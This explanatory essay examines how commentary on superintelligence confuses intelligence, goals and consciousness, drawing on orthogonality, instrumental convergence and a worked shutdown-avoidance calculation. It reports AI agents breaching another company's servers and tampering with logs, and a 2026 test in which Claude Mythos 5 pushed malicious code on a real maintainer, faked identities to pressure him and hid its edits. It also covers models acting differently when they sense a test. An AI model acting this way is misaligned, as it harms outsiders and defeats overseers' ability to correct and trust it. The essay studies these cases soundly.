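# Public understanding of superintelligence: how popular commentary confuses intelligence, intent and physical capability

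## What superintelligence means, and the questions it leaves open

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that would far surpass the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, such as mathematics, programming, planning, persuasion and scientific research. It remains hypothetical. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, when the mathematician Irving John Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", and it reached a wide readership in 2014 with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Since then the word has spread from philosophy and science fiction to company strategy, newspaper headlines and, in September 2026, a speech by the US president to the United Nations.

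Much public commentary assumes that a superintelligent machine would also have its own desires, become conscious, rebuild itself and escape from the laboratory. Other commentators find this scenario silly and conclude that there is nothing to worry about. Both groups treat separate questions about intelligence and these other properties as a single question.

### What the terms mean

Bostrom's definition, as quoted in AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon*, covers any intellect that would "greatly outperform the best current human minds" in many broad domains of thought. This breadth excludes machines such as pocket calculators, which beat every human at arithmetic but do nothing else. Bostrom also allows for different kinds of superiority: a machine could think much faster than people, pool many lesser intelligences into a large collective, or think better. Baum (2018), in *Countering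 Superintelligence Misinformation*, sets a higher bar, AI that is "significantly more intelligent than humans in all major respects". The difference would matter in deciding whether a given system was superintelligent. A machine that outclassed every mathematician and every lawyer but had poor judgement about people might meet Bostrom's definition but not Baum's.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower threshold, is AI that performs about as well as humans across most cognitive tasks. Writers set this threshold at quite different levels. Baum requires only reasoning across a wide range of domains. Ethan Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, requires AI to match most human experts at most of the intellectual work a person can do on a computer. He points out that this excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs.

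Both terms rest on some notion of intelligence. AI researchers often use Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition is about performance and doesn't specify the goals, so a system that ran a hospital superbly and a system that ran a fraud superbly could count as equally intelligent. It also doesn't require that the system experience anything.

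The everyday meaning of "intelligence" is looser than the researchers' definition. Amber Sinha (2026) recalls in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called it a "suitcase word" because people pack reasoning, perception, learning, planning and self-awareness into it. Someone who uses the word this way will naturally take "more intelligent than us" to mean "more self-aware than us", and perhaps "more wilful than us", although neither follows from the researchers' definition.

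### What the definition leaves open

The term "superintelligent" leaves open what a system aims at. The ability to achieve goals is compatible with a huge variety of goals, including ones the system's makers chose and ones its training produced by accident. The term also leaves open whether the system feels anything, because superintelligence is judged by performance, which observers can assess from outside.

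The definition of superintelligence also leaves open how such a system would come to exist. Good defined his machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He then argued that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Readers easily mistake this prediction for part of the definition, but a machine that met the definition would be superintelligent even if thousands of engineers had built it in slow steps.

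A system's power also depends on what it can act on. The same program would be far more powerful on a network with a bank account and a staff of contractors than on an isolated computer, though no more intelligent.

People on every side of the debate treat these questions as one. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a hostile essay by James O'Sullivan published in the magazine Noema in December 2025, observes that public talk always presents superintelligence as a mind "capable of recursive self-improvement and potentially hostile to human survival". If so, the usual description already assumes how superintelligence would arise and suggests what it might aim for, before anyone has argued for either. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports a recent warning by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that it is hard to imagine humanity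 keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Wang may be right, but his conclusion depends on assumptions about what the system pursues and what it has access to. The philosopher John Searle also treated the questions as one, but reached a reassuring conclusion. In Baum's summary, Searle argued that computers cannot be conscious, therefore cannot in a sense be intelligent, and therefore cannot have a motive to destroy humanity.

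### The Hawking headline

According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, many AI researchers roll their eyes at the headline "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind" and have lost count of similar ones. The institute complains that such headlines make a serious worry look foolish. It is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, so it is not a neutral party. In 2023 it coordinated an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments.

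Articles of this kind usually carry a picture of an evil-looking robot with a weapon, and they suggest that robots will rise up and kill people because they have become conscious, evil or both. The institute says this scenario contains as many as three misconceptions. The first is that the danger depends on consciousness. A driverless car that hits a pedestrian does the same harm whether or not it feels anything. The second is that the danger depends on malice. The institute argues that it comes from competence, since people who build a hydroelectric dam can flood an anthill without hating ants. The third is that the danger depends on robots. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals could cause harm with only an internet connection.

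Of the three misconceptions, only the one about robots appears in the headline's own words. The picture adds evil and consciousness, and the word "rise" reinforces them by suggesting a revolt. The institute does not dispute the word "disastrous". It agrees with the alarm but objects to the reasons newspapers give for it, so a reader who accepted all three corrections would have no reason to worry less.

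Corrections can go out of date too. The institute also listed as a myth the belief that people who worry about AI think superhuman AI is only a few years away. It wrote that most worried people on record guessed it was at least decades off, and AI researchers at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico gave a median date of 2045 for human-level AI. That description of the worried no longer holds, so anyone who repeats the correction today is spreading a mistake. Sinha reports that in September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, with a warning that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that days before Trump's UN speech that month, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told senators that Congress had about a year to act. Wang also expects superintelligence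 soon.

### Misconceptions and open disputes

Baum, whose larger interest is in how to prevent and correct misinformation, distinguishes claims about superintelligence that are already clearly false from those that are in dispute and may later prove false. A list of "myths" can obscure this difference by leading readers to treat every item as equally refuted. Baum asks for extra caution with this subject because superintelligence does not exist yet and few people have studied it, so the evidence is much thinner than it is on, say, vaccines and autism. He also acknowledges that claims lie along a continuum between the plainly false and the merely doubtful.

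Baum's main example of a clear falsehood is the psychologist Steven Pinker's claim that, as far as he knew, there were no projects to build an AGI, partly because it would be commercially dubious and partly because "the concept is barely coherent". A survey that Baum cites had identified 45 such projects. They included DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014 for £400 million; OpenAI, then a non-profit with $1 billion in pledged funding; and a project at Harvard, Pinker's university. Baum grants that Pinker may well not have known of any.

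The count refutes the claim that there were no projects. Baum's case against Pinker's phrase "barely coherent" is weaker. He points out that AGI research has a long intellectual history, a journal and a professional society, but astrology could claim the same, so these don't show that the idea is coherent. Writers also keep moving the threshold for AGI, which suggests that Pinker was partly right, even if he overstated his case. Pinker's commercial doubts have held up worst. O'Sullivan, a critic of the AGI companies, notes that some estimates value OpenAI at $500 billion.

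Baum treats the question of whether consciousness matters to superintelligence as an open dispute. He takes no side and quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who did not think the matter "entirely settled". The Future of Life Institute lists the same question under myths. A second dispute divides people who all take superintelligence seriously. Bostrom fears a "treacherous turn", in which an AI becomes able to deceive its testers before they realise that it is unsafe. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects developers to discover the problem by testing the system before it becomes superintelligent, an outcome known as the "sordid stumble". Baum says each could be right about different systems.

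Baum also calls the losing side of such disputes misinformation, because it will turn out to have been false all along. That seems a stretch, since nobody can correct an error before knowing who is making it, and while a dispute is unresolved, calling a view misinformation is just another way of disagreeing with it. But people can often spot a bad inference before they know whether its conclusion is true. Nobody knows for certain whether a superintelligence would harm people, but "it will be cleverer than us, so it will hate us" and "it will never feel anything, so it cannot hurt us" are both bad arguments.

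### Is the word itself the confusion?

Some critics would say that this sorting concedes too much, because the confusion starts with talk of superintelligence itself. AI Myths, the website of the researcher Daniel Leufer, presents one version of this argument. It says that all existing AI is narrow, meaning that a system does one task, is typically useless at any other, and breaks when someone makes even a minor change to the rules. General AI, on this account, is an aspiration. The site also cites the machine-learning researcher François Chollet, for whom intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. An octopus is good at the problem of being an octopus, just as a human is good at the problem of being human. If he is right, there is no general scale of intelligence for "superintelligence" to extend.

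The part about narrow AI is no longer true. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name helped with some long-unsolved problems and then scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. AI's abilities also extend beyond one subject. In November 2026, Mollick gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 several unrelated jobs. It made a film out of code, turned a tiny light-up keyboard into a games console, apparently without any public instructions to follow, and drew up a business plan after reading the public agendas of 201 local governments. It also made a website version of a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941.

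Yet the same systems fail at routine office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round. Epoch grades the output against the rubric it would apply to a human, and would consider it fine to hand over a task only if the model scored 100%. The leading models in October averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low text limit for the models it was testing that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. But Epoch had to drop a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 now does it acceptably most of the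 time.

Other measurements are uneven in the same way. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but only 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. On a test of real freelance projects, the best AI agent matched a paid professional 15.8% of the time, up from 2.5% for the best agent at the test's release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

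Observers draw different conclusions from this. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", while the newsletter Latent Space reported at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI's Greg Brockman thinks AGI is here. Chollet's point still has some force against the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which machines overtake humans, but it is much less convincing as a reason to dismiss broad machine ability as a fantasy.

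O'Sullivan argues that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are often the people building it, and that the warning helps them by presenting them as humanity's guardians and justifying enormous investment. He says it also draws attention away from harms that AI does today, such as the algorithms that direct and monitor warehouse workers, or the trauma of the people who screen violent images to train content filters. He calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". His argument plainly has some merit, and listeners have every reason to ask what a chief executive gains by forecasting the end of the world. But a motive for making a claim is not evidence against it, so someone could accept his whole account of who benefits and still believe that the danger is real. O'Sullivan does not really deny this, and he writes that his proposals do not depend on whether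 AGI arrives. He also credits the early theorists with clarifying questions of control and long-term risk.

Sinha argues that misleading metaphors distort alarmed and enthusiastic commentary equally. Programmers' shorthand, such as "neural networks" that "learn", falsely equates statistics with thought. Saying that a chatbot "hallucinates" implies a mind that normally perceives the truth, but the program performs the same operation whether its output is right or wrong. Sinha also objects to the terms "rogue agency" and "sandbox breakouts" in reports of an incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The objection to the vocabulary is fair, but the incident is alarming even in Sinha's own plainer account, in which the agents bypassed internal barriers, used leaked credentials to enter another company's servers and tampered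 with the logs.

Sinha was writing in the week after Donald Trump made the vocabulary considerably worse. On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that US documents would replace "artificial" intelligence with "super intelligence", which he called "much more accurate". Stan reports that his reason was that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The speech does not fit well with O'Sullivan's theory, which links the word to prophecies of doom. Trump used it while repeating that warnings about AI were a hoax and dismissing international supervision as a "globalist scheme", according to The Express Tribune's *Trump says US will henceforth call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026).

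An executive order followed on 29 September. It defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Giella quotes the law as covering a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", a description that also fits an email spam filter. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition. The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Jennifer Dickey in *AI by any other name?*. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying artificial intelligence. Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for language models that had reached, or nearly reached, super intelligence.

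Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, uses the word in another sense. He describes superintelligence as a collective system that has existed for thousands of years, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). By late 2026, an American could hear the word used for a hypothetical machine, a collective older than any computer, or the software on a government laptop. When Senator Bernie Sanders called in December for a ban on superintelligence, a voter who had learned the term from the White House might reasonably have thought he wanted to ban ordinary software such as spam filters.

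## Whether intelligence brings motives, and whether harm needs malice

The definition of superintelligence doesn't specify what a machine would try to do, so commentators make assumptions. Many expect a smarter machine to want to dominate people. Others expect it to be wise and kind, and some think the question is silly because a machine cannot have goals. Each assumption has a better argument for it than its opponents usually admit.

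### The drive to dominate

Intelligence and domination go together in humans, the only highly intelligent species we know. People compete for status, and they have taken over most of the planet from stronger or faster animals. The Future of Life Institute points out that humans control tigers because we are smarter, not stronger. People can easily infer from this that anything smarter than us will want to control us.

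In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Steven Pinker argues that the expectation that intelligent machines will seek power confuses intelligence with motivation. Intelligence helps a creature find new ways to reach a goal, but it doesn't supply the goal. Humans have both intelligence and a desire for power because natural selection happened to give them both, and Pinker thinks that stories of machine takeover project alpha-male psychology onto computers.

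The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, made the biological part of this argument in a 2019 Scientific American article, "Don't Fear the Terminator". They argue that evolution favours a drive to dominate in social species because dominant individuals tend to get more food and mates. Machines did not evolve this way, so they conclude that intelligence does not give machines a wish to rule, and that people should worry more about other people using AI as a weapon.

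Zador and LeCun's evolutionary argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence automatically brings a desire for power, but it is less good as a general reassurance. Today's language models did not evolve, but they learned from the writing of humans, who did, and that writing is full of ambition, rivalry and revenge. A system might also seek control only as a means to some other goal, a possibility the argument does not cover.

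### The orthogonality thesis

The philosophers Pinker thinks are too alarmed share his premise. Nick Bostrom named it the orthogonality thesis in a 2012 paper. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) quotes his description of intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means. Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, so you can't infer a system's position on one from its position on the other.

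The argument starts from the researchers' sense of intelligence, which covers prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The next premise is that reason alone does not supply motives. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) traces this idea to David Hume, who held that reason is the slave of the passions. Someone could know every fact about making paperclips and curing malaria and still have no reason to choose one over the other unless they already cared about something.

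The part of a machine that searches for plans can also be separate from the standard it uses to rank them. A chess program that looks for the best move will look just as skilfully for the worst one if a programmer reverses the sign of its score. If these premises are right, for almost any goal there could be a highly intelligent system that pursues it.

Bostrom did not want the thesis to depend on Hume's theory of motivation. Even if a cruel or pointless goal is irrational in some deep sense, a system with that goal could still be very good at prediction and planning, the abilities that would make it dangerous. He also hedged the thesis with "more or less", because a very simple system could not hold a complicated goal, and a system that wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

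The thesis is about what is possible. It doesn't give a probability that a real system will have a bad goal, or imply that engineers choose goals at random. Alarmed commentators sometimes forget this and move from "could have any goal" to "will probably have a terrible one".

Even the claim about possibility has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that any pairing of intelligence and goal could exist in any environment. The weak version is that each pairing could exist in at least one environment. The 2020 paper offers counterexamples only to the strong version. The literature review includes an example of how an environment can give a system reason to change its goals. If other agents' behaviour depends on the system's goals, it may do better by changing them so that it always honours contracts. These cases do not refute the weak version, which is enough to show that a superintelligence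 need not be kind.

### The hope that a smarter machine would be kind

People often connect knowledge with wisdom and wisdom with goodness. Gizmodo's *Everything You Know About Artificial Intelligence is Wrong* attributes this idea to Immanuel Kant and quotes David Chalmers as saying that if Kant is right, an intelligence explosion should bring "a morality explosion along with it". According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer hope that the ability to reason about how to achieve goals might yield real moral insight.

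Chalmers's sentence is conditional. A forum post, *A critique of MIRI's The Problem*, drops the condition and asserts that self-improvement "necessarily" leads to something called Superwisdom. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is much more measured. In an interview quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), she said she did not believe that a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values".

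Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told Gizmodo that there are plenty of smart war criminals, and that intelligence has just given them "the ability to be bad more intelligently". His example rules out any simple link between intelligence and virtue in humans, though defenders of Kant could reply that war criminals are not intelligent enough to count as counterexamples.

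The hope that a superintelligence would be moral because it is intelligent depends on several assumptions. Objective moral truths would have to exist, and the superintelligence would have to discover them. The discovery would then have to change its behaviour, although many people do things they know are wrong. Finally, the truths would have to favour humans. A machine that gave equal weight to every animal's suffering might judge humans harshly for factory farming.

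*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a system that revises its own goals as following a path through the space of possible goals, which may end at a stable point where the revisions stop. Most points could be stable if the orthogonality thesis is right, but only one is if reason leads everyone to a single true morality. Between these extremes, there might be a modest number of stable points, some much better for people than others. Engineers would then have to start the system in a region from which its revisions would lead to a good one, so there would still be a safety problem even if Kant was partly right about reason leading to morality.

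Some people also hope that a superintelligence would be too clever to misunderstand us. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, told Gizmodo that most doomsday scenarios are incoherent because they require a machine to recognise that its plan to destroy humanity results from a design glitch and carry it out anyway. He argued that a machine that reasoned so badly would have made itself too stupid to be dangerous long before then. Peter McIntyre, also of the Future of Humanity Institute, agreed that a superintelligence would know exactly what we meant, but he doubted that this would help, since people understand that a mouse wants food and shelter and still don't want it in the house.

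### Values from evolution and from human writing

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to orthogonality on different grounds. Bostrom illustrates the idea with a machine that pursues paperclip production so single-mindedly that it turns the whole Earth into paperclips. The paper calls this highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. In living things, perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs.

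That seems right about organisms, and it is a useful warning against treating a mind as a planner that can be given any goal. But wolves and wasps have value-laden intelligence too, so even if every real intelligence comes with some values, they may not be human values.

 

The argument from human writing is more specific. A language model learns by predicting what people write, and doing that well requires picking up how people judge promises, cruelty and fairness. Developers then train it further to be helpful and to respect limits. It therefore doesn't start with anything like a random goal, and a paperclip machine with no trace of human concerns is a poor comparison.

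This is probably the best reason for optimism about the systems companies actually build, but it has weak points. A model that predicts human writing has to predict swindlers and tyrants as well as saints. It may also learn what people value without acting on those values. Later training that rewards finished tasks could make its behaviour depart from the judgements it learned earlier.

### Goals without feelings

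The belief that machines cannot have goals comes from the everyday sense of "goal", in which having one involves wanting something. The belief has a decent case behind it, since a basic chatbot does nothing until somebody types, and people are using shorthand when they say that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees.

The Future of Life Institute uses a heat-seeking missile to illustrate that goal-directed behaviour requires no feeling of purpose. The missile's sensor detects a hot engine, its guidance system works out the direction, and its fins steer it that way. If the aircraft swerves, the missile follows, whereas a falling rock might hit the aircraft but would not change course to do so. The simplest way to predict the missile's path is to suppose that it has the goal of hitting the target. The institute remarks that nobody chased by such a missile would be reassured by the claim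 that machines can't have goals.

The example shows that a machine can have a goal in the sense that matters to its target. It doesn't show, as people sometimes assume, that every clever machine has one lasting goal. A machine could outperform every human at each task people set it without carrying any aim from one task to the next, even though the institute says that a superintelligent AI is by definition very good at attaining its goals. People can find out whether a system steers towards an outcome, and for how long, by watching it. Companies now sell AI agents that work on their own for hours, so the reply that AI "only answers questions" is weaker than it used to be.

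### Harm without hatred

If a machine can have a goal without feelings, it can also do harm without ill will. In the institute's example, people who want electricity build a dam that floods an anthill in the valley, because nobody values the ants enough to move the dam.

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expressed the same worry in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He was concerned that a system could destroy humanity as a side effect of using all available resources for its goal, whether that was making paperclips, winning an election or detecting terrorists. He thought advanced AI probably wouldn't "wake up" or turn malicious, and that stories in which it does treat machines too much like people.

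The builders destroy the anthill only if their project conflicts with the ants' survival, they care little about ants, and the ants cannot stop them. The example shows that indifference can be deadly, but it is no reason to think that a superintelligence would be indifferent. Cook (2026), in *Super-intelligent AI won’t kill us*, treats it more like a forecast. He writes that a superintelligence would have goals "we cannot begin to fathom", and then that it would probably have no more regard for us than we have for ants or spiders. If its goals are unfathomable, it is hard to see how he can know that.

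Muehlhauser was more careful, writing that his points alone did not establish a serious existential threat because the technical problems might turn out to be easier than they looked.

### Why different goals favour the same steps

The case for expecting conflict rests on a second thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that the same intermediate aims help achieve many different final goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out an early version in 2008, arguing that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took precautions, because it cannot win games while it is off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives Bostrom's list of such aims, which includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

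Suppose a system has a 90% chance of finishing its task if people leave it running, but there is a 20% chance that someone switches it off first. Its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Now suppose it can prevent the switch-off, but doing so takes time and effort that reduce its chance of finishing from 90% to 85%. A pure maximiser, which always takes the action with the highest expected score for its goal, will prevent the switch-off because 85% is higher than 72%.

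The result is the same whether the task is fetching coffee or curing malaria. If success is worth some amount V, the system compares 0.85V with 0.72V, and V cancels out. The system doesn't need a survival instinct either. With these numbers, preventing a switch-off has the higher expected value whenever the chance of one is above about 5.6%.

The result depends on the assumption that the task fails after the switch-off. If colleagues would finish the job with a probability of 0.65, leaving the switch alone gives 0.72 + (0.2 × 0.65) = 0.85, and the advantage of blocking it disappears. The example also assumes that the system knows about the switch and can easily block it, which depends on its means of action.

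Most of all, it assumes that the goal counts only finished tasks. Suppose the goal also includes deferring to people, so that interfering with the switch lowers the score by 0.2. Prevention then scores 0.65, less than the 0.72 for leaving the switch alone. But such a goal is fiddly to get right. If designers score an obedient stop at 1, the system does better by provoking people into switching it off than by working, which scores only 0.9. If they score an obedient stop at exactly 0.9, the system gains nothing by either provoking a switch-off or preventing one. Training a real system to behave this way may be hard, even though the number is easy to write down.

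The result also might not hold for a system that doesn't maximise. A system that accepts the first plan with at least a 0.7 chance of success could choose one with a 0.72 chance that leaves the switch alone. But the plan that blocks the switch also meets that threshold, so the system could choose it instead. If the threshold is 0.8, only the blocking plan meets it.

LeCun and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, argued publicly online about almost exactly this in 2019. Russell said that a robot whose only reward came from fetching coffee would disable a person who might switch it off, even if it had no hatred or built-in instinct. LeCun replied that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. They disagreed mainly about how reliably people can build in those safeguards, rather than about the nature of intelligence.

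How much the thesis predicts is also in dispute. Some versions rely on a claim about how goals are distributed, and *The Veto Variable* mentions a critique in which the philosopher Gallow questions how anyone could specify that distribution. *The Veto Variable* avoids this problem by starting from premises about persistence, but it concedes that knowing the direction of a pressure without its size yields "an incentive, not a prediction". The switch-off example has the same limit, since its numbers are only illustrative.

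### Does extermination follow?

Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, shares the fear of autonomous, self-improving AI, but objects that people jump from "vastly more intelligent than us" to "it may eventually exterminate us" as though every step in between were obvious. Even if a superintelligence were autonomous, had goals incompatible with ours and regarded us as a threat, he asks why it would choose extermination. He suggests it could instead negotiate, deter us, isolate itself or make itself indispensable. It could also leave, since nearly everything else within its reach is empty, and fighting more than eight billion people over one planet looks like a needless risk.

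He also accuses the pessimists of inconsistency, because they imagine a machine inventive enough to escape any containment and defeat any government, but not inventive enough to find a way to avoid the conflict. Plants and fungi have exchanged nutrients for hundreds of millions of years without caring about each other, and he sees no obvious reason why people and machines could not have a similar exchange.

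Much of this is right. Extermination doesn't follow from superior intelligence, even when combined with conflicting goals. The switch-off example supports his point about the drawbacks of fighting. Even a pure maximiser would leave the switch alone if blocking it meant a war that cut the chance of success to 0.6.

However, his alternatives include a superintelligence manipulating us and making itself "impossible to control". Existential risk covers a permanent loss of human control over the future as well as extinction, so some of his peaceful outcomes would still count as catastrophes. The argument from empty space also has a gap, because a system that always benefits from more resources could use both the asteroids and the Earth, and the Earth is closer. Mutual benefit, as he says himself, depends on the right conditions, and it may end when one side can get what it needs more easily alone.

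Kornetzke also suggests that a superintelligence might treasure the biosphere as a library that took four billion years to write, and might help people fix their governments and economies. A machine that valued knowledge might well do the first, and one that valued human welfare might do the second, but neither value comes with intelligence. He infers benevolent motives from intelligence, although he objects when others infer hostile motives in the same way.

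### The July 2026 incident

These arguments mostly concern imaginary machines, but in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, recorded harmful conduct by a real one. Its *Incident Report* describes a routine test in which AI agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The institute ran the challenge 122 times across seven models. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the agents did not break out of anything.

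In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

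Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The institute concluded that it acted to complete its task and that deception was a by-product. The test's design contributed. No instruction forbade deceiving people, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that no permitted solution existed. But the agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

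During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. If it honestly believed this, the incident would be much less worrying. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation for AISI. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation where it could not hurt anyone, and separately asked it about the situation.

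When given about four clarifications and asked about the attack, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that it would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued in all 25 runs, counting preparations as well as attempts. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it went ahead in three of 25 runs.

Its reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. It cited a file that many human programmers keep for their AI assistants, and sometimes the date, 2026, although that was the actual year. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task, though they say this is difficult to analyse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)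 also blames motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, along with failures of operational security.

None of this establishes malice. Malice would mean that harming the maintainer was part of the aim, but the recorded actions make sense as ways to solve the challenge. A system that wanted to hurt people would also have little reason to excuse its actions by claiming that no person was there. The evidence cannot rule out other motives, because much of it is the model's own written reasoning and answers, which the researchers cannot verify with certainty. But the agent's actions put the maintainer at risk even if it had no wish to harm him.

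The experiment also bears on the hope that models absorb human values from human writing. Mythos 5 could often recognise that the attack would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway. Five of the other six models in the main comparison showed the same gap between their answers about right and wrong and their actions at least some of the time.

The behaviour also did not simply rise with ability. In a further set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Better training may explain the improvement, but Järviniemi and colleagues are not confident that it does, because the newer Claude models also recognised more often that they might be in a test of their conduct. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain, because the model stated in 89%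 of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also never tried to deliver an attack, but the reasons it wrote down were mostly practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5's were mostly harm or the limits of the task. Both models scored zero, but only Opus 5.5's main reasons would still apply if the attack became easy.

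## Whether consciousness matters to the danger

The researchers who investigated the July incident attributed Mythos 5's conduct to its task and its excuses, without settling whether it felt anything. In many popular stories about AI, though, the machine is a useful tool until it "wakes up" and begins to feel, and then it turns on its makers. Some sceptics agree that a computer would have to wake up to be a threat, and are reassured because they believe it never will.

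News reports sometimes link ability to consciousness without arguing for the connection. Gault (2026), in *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*, reports that several technology leaders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, expect AGI within a few years, and describes AGI as "sentient machines". AGI is a threshold of performance, so this description turns a forecast about what machines will be able to do into one that they will have feelings. Academic writing can also blur the distinction. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the boundaries between AGI, superintelligence and artificial consciousness as "fluid" and ties all three to worries about existential risk. Pauketat and Manoli (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, note that stories about AI entangle autonomy with the capacity to feel.

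### What "conscious" means here

Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as the taste of chocolate or the pain of a toothache. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system. Sentience usually means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad.

In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, VanRullen (2025) separates this from several other things that people call consciousness. One is the use of information to guide reasoning and action, which most recent AI systems do trivially, because the results of some computations feed into others. Another is self-reference. A chatbot calls itself "I" because its training encourages it to, so the word is not evidence of an inner life.

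Self-monitoring is a separate matter, and it does affect safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes "situational awareness" in terms of what a model can do: report facts about itself, recognise its circumstances and adjust its behaviour. A model that can name its maker or tell a test from real use may feel nothing, but it could still choose to behave well only when people are watching. This is why Järviniemi and colleagues were cautious about the good scores of the newer Claude models, which often recognised that they might be in a test. People who fear "self-aware" AI therefore have a point if they mean a system that tracks its own situation.

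### Searle's argument

In October 2014, John Searle made the best-known case that an unconscious computer cannot be a threat, in a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books. His argument builds on his 1980 "Chinese room" thought experiment. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for handling Chinese symbols so well that people outside think a Chinese speaker is replying. The person still understands none of it. Searle thought that a computer is in the same position, and that running a program is therefore not enough to produce understanding or consciousness.

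In the review, Searle granted that only behaviour matters when a computer flies a plane or wins at chess. But he argued that if the worry is a malicious superintelligence, the malice has to be real, and MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes him as saying that "[w]ithout consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real". He could easily imagine a person programming robots to kill everyone in sight, but he ruled out computers setting out to do so on their own, because he thought they have no beliefs or desires to act on.

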